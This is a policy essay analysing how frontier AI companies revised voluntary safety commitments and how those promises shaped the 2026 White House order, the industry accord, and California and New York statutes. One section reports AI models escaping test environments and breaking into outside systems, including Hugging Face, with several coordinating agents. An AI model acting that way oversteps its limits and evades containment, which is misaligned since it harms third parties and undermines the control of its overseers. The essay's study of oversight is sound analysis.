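xAI's changes were mostly to its verbs. In February 2025 it wrote that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, and in August that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it had defined as a substantial acceleration over the pace of 2020 to 2024, "e.g. 2x". The next version referred only to "historical rates". An outsider could have tried to check the first definition, but would hardly know where to start with the second. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes.

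Anthropic gave up the most. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. The new version has no such unilateral commitment. Anthropic (2026) said it based the revision on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Semafor reported that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

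Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic could reply that its earlier policy reserved the right to lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones. The Seoul commitments also allow signatories to change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic did so at length. It arguably followed the procedure it had agreed to in Seoul while giving up the most important thing it had promised there. Because signatories can change their approach in this way, the commitments are worth much less than they seemed to be in May 2024.

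The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause by many companies and countries, on terms everyone could verify, but neither has offered to pause first.

### Why conditions about rivals matter

Rules that depend on what competitors do are a sensible response to the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described. But when every company has such a rule, the least careful company can loosen the restrictions on all the others.

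Risk can also increase while every company follows the rules. Suppose each company may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk from models already available. If the risk starts at 100, the first release can raise it to 110 and the second to 121. After ten such releases the risk is about 259, though no company has broken its rule. A fixed limit of 150 would have stopped the fifth release.

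The critics' theory predicts that companies will loosen their promises when the threat of law fades. The dates don't fit this prediction very well. OpenAI's first revision came three months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, but xAI's came a month before California enacted SB 53, and Anthropic's came after that law was in force. Competition explains more of the pattern, and both OpenAI and Anthropic referred to it.

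The prospect of a law may instead have encouraged companies to weaken their commitments. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, so developers have a reason to write "may" rather than "will". Online platforms in Europe did much the same when audits of their disinformation code were approaching. There is no direct evidence that this was xAI's motive.

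### Revision as learning

Companies can reasonably defend revising their frameworks. They wrote the first versions before anyone had much experience with dangerous models, so mistakes were to be expected. A company that discovers a better test should use it, and it should not keep a bad threshold just because it is in writing.

Rigid promises can make a company less honest with itself. If a certain test result would force it to stop all training, its staff have a strong incentive to decide the result was ambiguous. A more flexible policy might make it easier for them to admit that a model is dangerous and discuss what to do. The Frontier Model Forum has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

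Some revisions fit this defense well because they add safeguards in response to something the company has learned about its models. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was rewriting its framework as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said the events had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent.

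The defense is weaker when a company learns only that its rivals are moving fast. That may justify a change of strategy, but it doesn't show that the old safeguards were unnecessary. Learning should also sometimes make promises more specific, but the changes that Stelling and colleagues traced at xAI and Google DeepMind made them less specific. The researchers acknowledge that a company may have improved its internal practice while simplifying its public document, but nobody outside the company could know.

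A company that changes its voluntary commitments should at least publish a list of the changes with a reason for each. In a revised version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 policy at length, though they note the loss of the pause commitment. Revising a threshold a year before any model comes near it looks like learning, but if the revision comes a week before a model would cross it, people will suspect that the company is avoiding its commitment.

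### Telling real compliance from nominal compliance

The best evidence of compliance would be a decision that a company made against its commercial interest because of its promise, such as delaying a profitable model. OpenAI provided a partial example in August 2026, when it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause slowed the company in a close race with competitors. But OpenAI chose the length of the pause, and it might have paused even without a commitment, because the decision followed an embarrassing incident.

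Researchers could also compare a company's practices before and after it signed, and compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. So far, studies mostly describe what companies say they do at a single point in time. Records of which models a company tested, when it tested them and what it changed afterward would be much more informative, especially if they included models the public never saw.

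Someone independent would have to examine those records. None of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic promised a third-party compliance review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that the right person had signed a safety report without checking whether the report was correct.

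An auditor with more access could settle questions that can't be settled from public documents. To check the promise about model weights, for example, the auditor could select employees at random and test whether any who don't need the weights can open them. The company could then publish the result without revealing how its security works.

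## How companies shaped the White House order and accord of 2026

In September 2026, six leading companies promised at the White House to hire outside auditors, which the commitments of 2023 had not required. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly drafted the promise. Four months earlier, federal officials had drafted an executive order on testing new models. Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, then signed a nearly identical order in June. Both measures are voluntary, but officials wrote the order and a company executive apparently wrote most of the promise, so comparing them helps show how much the author matters.

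### Mythos and the tests that already existed

The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, Fortune, 2026) reports that the company shared it with the government and with a few technology companies and financial institutions, under a program called Project Glasswing.

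CAISI was already testing new models under voluntary agreements that began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In early 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it had signed agreements with frontier developers to test models before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The participants included Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

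But Kahn writes that CAISI's experts may not have the intelligence agencies' hacking expertise or access to classified information. Officials therefore had a reason to want other testers for a model that was dangerous because it could hack. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to do the testing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reported in May that CAISI was already forming a task force with other agencies to run classified evaluations.

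Officials also disagreed about whether the tests should be compulsory. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters then signed a letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% of Republican voters favored government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

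The White House was already controlling access to Mythos without an order. Kahn cites press reports that it stopped Anthropic from sharing the model with more companies on national security grounds. It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. Anthropic had chosen to hold Mythos back, but now it seemed to need permission to share it more widely.

### The draft was voluntary

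Officials spent weeks on the draft, with extensive input from tech leaders, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's report. Its part on frontier models would have worked as follows:

1. Agencies would build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
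2. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was working on met that definition.
3. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government would work together to choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

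News reports disagree about whether the draft order would have required companies to take part. The Next Web described a mandatory 90-day review and said the draft would have given the government formal authority to evaluate models. A Reuters story carried by The Standard cited sources who called the framework voluntary. The Washington Post also called it voluntary, and Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that did the same.

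Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft order, which directed agencies to "design a voluntary framework" and ruled out any mandatory license, preclearance or permit. The draft contained neither a reporting duty for developers nor the 14-day minimum that the New York Times reported, which may have come from another version.

Companies had also asked for a 14-day window. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, for Politico, that industry officials had pressed the White House to cut the window from 90 days. One of their sources said industry officials also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The draft gave the NSA the final say on which models were covered, so companies may have won that point before anyone phoned the president. But the intelligence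 agencies wanted the same thing and could have won it without the companies' help.

### The canceled signing

Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday, May 21. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favored voluntary vetting. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had attended briefings on the draft that week. He told officials he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter window.

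On Wednesday night Sacks began to raise objections. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff, and a senior official told Politico that the call "derailed" the order. The Washington Post's report gives his main arguments and the officials' replies:

- Sacks said reviews would slow American companies and could cost the country its lead over China. Some officials thought China could use new models in attacks if nobody had reviewed them first.
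- He feared delays to small updates of existing models. The drafters answered that minor updates would not have to wait.
- He warned that a later administration could abuse the system. Officials replied that a later president would not be bound by the order anyway.
- He and other tech figures thought companies would in practice need the government's approval to release a model, whatever the order called itself. The drafters had tried to prevent this with the clause against licensing.

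A future president could write a stricter order from scratch, as the officials said, but doing so would be easier with a threshold, a testing staff and a set of cooperative companies already in place. Sacks's fear of unofficial licensing was also reasonable, given what had happened with Mythos. But that had happened without an order, so canceling the order did not protect against it. Frazier and Rozenshtein make this point by quoting Dean Ball, who called the existing arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless".

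Zuckerberg's role in the cancellation is less clear, as is that of Elon Musk, who runs xAI and SpaceX. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Axios reported that all three had spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post credited the three with helping to persuade him, but one of its sources said the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters that the signing was off.

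Musk denied the story, writing that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" (Pigman 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterward. This leaves good evidence for Sacks's call but doubtful evidence for Musk's and Zuckerberg's.

Politico's sources said the delay was partly because several chief executives couldn't come at such short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send deputies. Trump may also have needed little persuading. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation".

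### What changed by June 2

Trump signed the order privately twelve days later. The signed text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Set beside the leaked draft, it looks like this:

| Provision | Unsigned draft, May | Signed order, June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to covered models | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
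| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | Same |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST, its standards agency | Agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
| Licensing | No authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit | Same, word for word |
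| Software flaws | Treasury sets up a voluntary clearinghouse to find and fix them | Same |
| Government networks | Agencies strengthen their own defenses within 30 days | Same |
| Crime | Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | Same |

The remaining differences are trivial, such as "Federal Government" where the draft had "U.S. Government". Neither text mentions CAISI by name.

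The Next Web made the industry's victory look much larger than it was by describing the draft's review as mandatory. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, gave an assessment closer to the texts. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he called the order a "minor win" for the tech industry. He thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

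Loring, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Oversight by Invitation*, an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, that cutting the review window by 60 days, or two-thirds, would have been a real loss if the reviews did useful safety work. They infer that the administration saw the window mainly as a burden on competitiveness. That may be too harsh, because officials could have valued the reviews and still accepted a shorter window to get a signature.

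The government's testing capacity matters too. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified as covered models, the government would have had about six to examine at once under a 90-day window and about two under a 30-day window. Either way, a new model would have arrived every two weeks, so a fixed staff would have had the same number of working hours for each. A longer window mainly helps with tests that can't be hurried, and gives agencies more time to repair their own systems.

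Both versions had a bigger weakness. The time limit depends on when a developer releases a model to "trusted partners", a term the order doesn't define. Loring and colleagues conclude that the developer largely controls whether and when the period starts. The words "up to" also mean a company could offer the government a single day and still stay within the framework.

### A framework few people could read

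Anthropic called the order "an important step" within hours of the signing and promised to help carry it out. The same day, it expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. Loring and colleagues think the endorsement made sense for Anthropic because the order largely adopted an arrangement the industry had already built for itself.

Microsoft was less happy with how Washington was handling AI. In July, Fortune quoted its president, Brad Smith, describing the approach as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Microsoft had asked for licensing in 2023, so it presumably objected more to the lack of clear written rules than to oversight itself.

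Critics disagreed over whether the order went too far or not far enough. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute saw a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would use such orders to control other aspects of AI, including content. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted the review, had complained when Trump canceled the signing that a voluntary measure should have been the minimum but was the most this administration would accept.

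The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they kept the result private and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on August 4 to try to end the confusion. A small developer that wasn't at the meeting could hardly volunteer for a program whose terms it didn't know. The secrecy also gave the leading companies an advantage that wasn't written into the order.

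### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The breach helped push OpenAI to rewrite its safety framework. By early August, the company had described how several autonomous agents coordinated during the incident.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These disclosures weakened an argument Sacks had made on his podcast in May, that government approval before release would solve "a problem that didn't really exist" because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. The harm at Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had not released, so withholding them from the public could not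 have prevented it.

A review shortly before release would also have come too late, because these incidents happened during testing inside the companies. The June order covers models that are nearly ready for trusted partners, but preventing such incidents requires controls throughout development.

By August, officials were discussing a national AI regulator. Politico reported that Zuckerberg raised concerns about the idea in a call with Trump during the week of August 17 (summarized in Constantin 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). By early September, the two remaining options were an industry-funded body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one Hollywood's trade association runs for films.

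Constantin treats both options as self-regulation, but they differ greatly. Stockbrokers have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them under a federal agency's supervision. An AI regulator with those powers would have been far stricter than anything in the June order, even if companies had funded it.

### Zuckerberg's draft

The accord took about a week to put together. Gold's Semafor report, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026), traced the idea to a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. They discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about principles that the main AI companies could all accept.

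Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives before they had lunch with Trump on September 29, and Huang helped win them over. Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, who called Zuckerberg the chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The sources were anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Still, the evidence is much better than for Zuckerberg's part in the May cancellation, because two news organizations agree on the main facts and no one involved seems to have denied them.

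The full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) In just one page of text, it commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
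2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The language on hacking clearly reflects the summer's incidents. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the four steps into law might make sense as the technology develops, and said they would carry them out "regardless of whether this is required" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

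The companies gave up little by agreeing to that clause on future law, because it doesn't commit them to support any particular bill. It is also weaker than the 2023 commitments, whose signatories expected regulation to replace their promises. Still, a legislator who wants compulsory audits can now quote six leading companies as saying that audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future".

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text has no penalties, and at first it had no dates. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump said he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls,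 release AI deal following White House luncheon*).

### Who signed

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir came to the lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

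Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although both develop AI models and had signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Their absence doesn't show that they oppose oversight. Microsoft has asked for stricter rules than these, and a company might reasonably hesitate to sign a document that a competitor circulated on short notice. Nvidia did sign, which is surprising because it makes most of its money from chips, and the accord applies only to its comparatively small business of training models.

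### The deadlines

On December 3, officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and announced dates for putting the accord into practice. (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took its place.) CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the White House's account:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
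|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

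Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported the same dates three days later. The dates are an improvement on 2023, when nobody at the White House had the job of checking anything. Oddly, though, companies are to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The board committees might also hold their first reviews on the day the standards take effect, when they would have almost no record to examine. The words "aim to" mean that a company could miss the date for its board review without strictly breaking its promise.

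### Did companies block oversight or accept more of it?

Critics can describe 2026 as a series of government retreats. Officials talked about licensing in mid-May, but by June they had settled for a voluntary review of new models that lasted at most 30 days. When they turned to the idea of a national regulator in August, Zuckerberg objected, and six weeks later he offered an alternative without one. Maxwell and colleagues' theory of self-regulation would predict roughly this pattern.

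The companies may have had little to block, which weakens this account. Trump disliked regulation before anyone called him, and no published draft of the order required a license. The companies also disagreed with one another. Two of the leading developers supported the May draft, and the man who stopped it was an investor and former official. The May draft was voluntary from the start, so it doesn't fit the headline on Constantin's article, which claimed that every binding review Washington had proposed became voluntary.

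The accord can also be seen as a concession that companies made under pressure. They had just disclosed that their models were hacking strangers, voters were worried about AI and data centers, and midterm elections were five weeks away. The promises were new for at least some of the companies. In August 2025, xAI had dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, and thirteen months later Musk agreed to an outside auditor. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, wrote the accord's text.

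The audits were a smaller step for other signatories. Anthropic had already promised a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, and OpenAI had asked in June for a federal law requiring annual audits. In July, Illinois had enacted a law requiring audits from 2028, so the largest developers were promising something they would soon have to do anyway.

The accord asks more of companies than the June order in one respect. The order asks a company only to show the government a model, while the accord asks it to pay for auditors, set up a team and involve its board. But government testers examine the model themselves under the order, whereas the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and nothing in the accord entitles the government or the public to see their findings.

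This contrast is the best evidence of what a company gains by writing the text. Pressure probably explains why the companies accepted audits, since they had gone years without jointly promising them. But the executives who wrote the accord decided to keep the results inside the company, and officials who helped with the text either agreed or didn't insist otherwise. The government later helped set the dates, which came out of a meeting with its task force.

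### What the deadlines can show

The companies had 28 days from the announcement to hire an auditor. That deadline is easy to check and meet, but it is too short for a serious audit. The date of the contract will matter less than its terms, such as whether the auditor can examine unreleased models and whether the company can dismiss an auditor who reports something embarrassing.

Knowing which companies meet the deadlines would be more informative. If only Anthropic and OpenAI are ready on time, the accord may have done little more than record what they already planned to do. If xAI and Meta also hire auditors with proper access, that would be good evidence that a voluntary promise can change a company's conduct even without penalties.

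A company could be a few weeks late without acting in bad faith, because few firms know how to audit a frontier model and six companies will be looking for them at the same time. The White House's response to a delay would be more revealing. If a company missed the date and officials neither named it nor set a new deadline, that would show that breaking a "morally binding" commitment has no consequences.

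Meeting every deadline would not settle whether promises replace law. Companies that wanted to head off a statute would have a strong reason to be punctual, because they could then tell Congress the problem was under control. A better test would be how companies responded if a legislator proposed making the same audits compulsory and sending the results to a public agency. A company that had honestly accepted outside scrutiny would have little reason to object to the audits, though it might still argue about who should see the reports.

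## From voluntary promises to state law in California, New York and Illinois

If voluntary commitments lead to law, their terms should appear in statutes at nearly full strength. California passed a law on frontier models in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, and New York and Illinois followed. The drafts and many of the companies' letters are public, so outsiders can see which promises became law and which provisions were dropped after companies objected. The promise to publish safety frameworks became law mostly intact, but the promise to hold back a dangerous model did not.

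### SB 1047 and the letters about it

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of his next bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety plan, protection against hackers and the ability to shut the whole model down before they began training. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

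The early drafts were harsher. They allowed for criminal penalties and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, would have created a Frontier Model Division to review each developer's annual certification report.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state act against a company with poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic preferred a "deterrence model", in which companies would work out their own precautions and face serious consequences if these failed. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said his August amendments took the company's concerns into account. techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*, a copy of a news report, reports that the changes included replacing criminal penalties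 with civil ones and narrowing the attorney general's powers. The amendments also abolished the planned division, and courts would now consider a company's safety plan when deciding whether it was liable for harm.

Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), another state agency took over some of the division's powers and could still set binding requirements for private auditors. Anthropic (2024) listed this among its remaining concerns. Still, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

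The deterrence model, like negligence lawsuits, works least well for the largest disasters, which were the bill's focus. But enforcing rules before harm occurs requires officials who can recognize adequate precautions, and there were few such officials in 2024.

Most other companies opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that it would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that rules on frontier safety should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta worried especially about developers of open models, who can't control how other people use their models. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments added flexibility but still saw "substantial problems" in how the bill worked.

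OpenAI, Google and Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments only three months earlier. They had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds, and SB 1047 would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The tests differed because companies chose their own thresholds, while a court could have decided what was unreasonable. The companies also had other complaints about the bill, but they were still opposing a binding rule close to their own promise, which counts against the view that promises prepare the way for law.

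### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored how people used a model, so strict standards would apply to a large model's most basic functions as well as to critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

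Newsom did not mention the companies' voluntary promises in his message, although critics of such promises would expect a governor in his position to say that companies were already dealing with the problem. He cited the US AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, and risk analyses by his own agencies. The critics can claim some support from this, because the institute's guidance was voluntary and its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were a month old, but a direct reference to the promises would have been much stronger evidence.

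Newsom also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) thanked him for the veto, said the bill had "missed the mark in key ways" and expected work on new standards the following year.

### The expert group and SB 53

The same day, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley led the resulting working group. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It cited the example of the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about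 lung cancer. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their products, so the group wanted them to share that knowledge with policymakers and outside experts.

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on this report. It was a much smaller bill:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Models over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
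| Safety framework | Developer adopts a safety plan with required safeguards | Developer writes, publishes and follows a framework, with required topics but no required standard |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Audits | Annual outside audit | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
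| Liability | Attorney general can sue over deaths, injuries, property damage and imminent threats to public safety | No new liability for harm |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

A first fine under SB 1047 could have reached about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. Under SB 53, the largest fine for one violation amounts to at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

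Newsom's stated objections explain only part of the difference between SB 53 and the bill he vetoed. He had objected to a threshold based on model size, yet SB 53 kept it and added one based on company size, though his experts had cautioned against using company size. SB 53's main duties also left out some developers that the vetoed bill would have covered, whereas a bill based only on his veto message should have been broader. The experts' report explains the emphasis on disclosure, and the companies' objections explain much of the rest.

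### What the opposition removed from SB 53

SB 53 passed the state Senate 37–0 and then lost several of its stricter terms in the Assembly. The Assembly committee's analysis lists these changes among those that legislators made "to address opposition concerns":

- The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
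- The revenue threshold for a "large" developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature instead.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, so outside red-teamers and auditors don't have it.
- Risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally became confidential. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries.
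- Some kinds of incident now count only if they actually cause harm.

The removal of the audits is good evidence for the critics' view, especially since the governor's experts had stressed independent evaluation. However, the analysis doesn't show which opposing company or group was responsible for each change.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's long list of supporters, which also included labor unions and AI safety groups. The opponents included BSA and the Chamber of Progress, while CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, a network of technology executives, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. No other leading developer appeared on either list, but *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news report reposted by the blog meetrajeshwar, described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

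In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have let a voluntary agreement replace the state's rules. The final law allows much less. The state may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is roughly as strict as its own requirements, but only for incident reporting.

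Even after the September amendments, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet still objected to the bill. They called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before the state could punish it. They thought quarterly summaries about internal models were unnecessary and might attract hackers. They also wanted the law to cover small developers of powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. This was a fair point, and the governor's experts had made it too. But it was a surprising request from groups that often speak for small businesses, and it may have been tactical, since a broader bill would have drawn more opposition.

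Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 is the best example so far of a company behaving as the first-step view predicts. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, and warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs. Anthropic wanted its rivals to be required to follow the practices it already followed. It also preferred SB 53 to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, so it was supporting a bill that required little of it.

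Five months later, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause development. SB 53 was in force by then but did not prevent this. The law requires a large developer to follow its framework but allows it to rewrite that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). The Seoul commitments had allowed much the same.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

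### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It was stricter than the final SB 53. The bill would have fined developers up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a serious incident, and contractors would have had whistleblower protection. The bill would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, similar to the ban in SB 1047.

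Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the bill with language close to SB 53's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. They also removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York still differed from California by keeping its 72-hour deadline and adding an oversight office in its financial regulator.

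New York's bill also lost its audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that New York initially passed the requirement and then "quietly stripped" it after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. But New York may have removed it earlier, before the bill passed. In September 2025, the California committee compared the passed version of the RAISE Act with SB 53, which had just lost its own audit requirement, and did not list audits among the differences.

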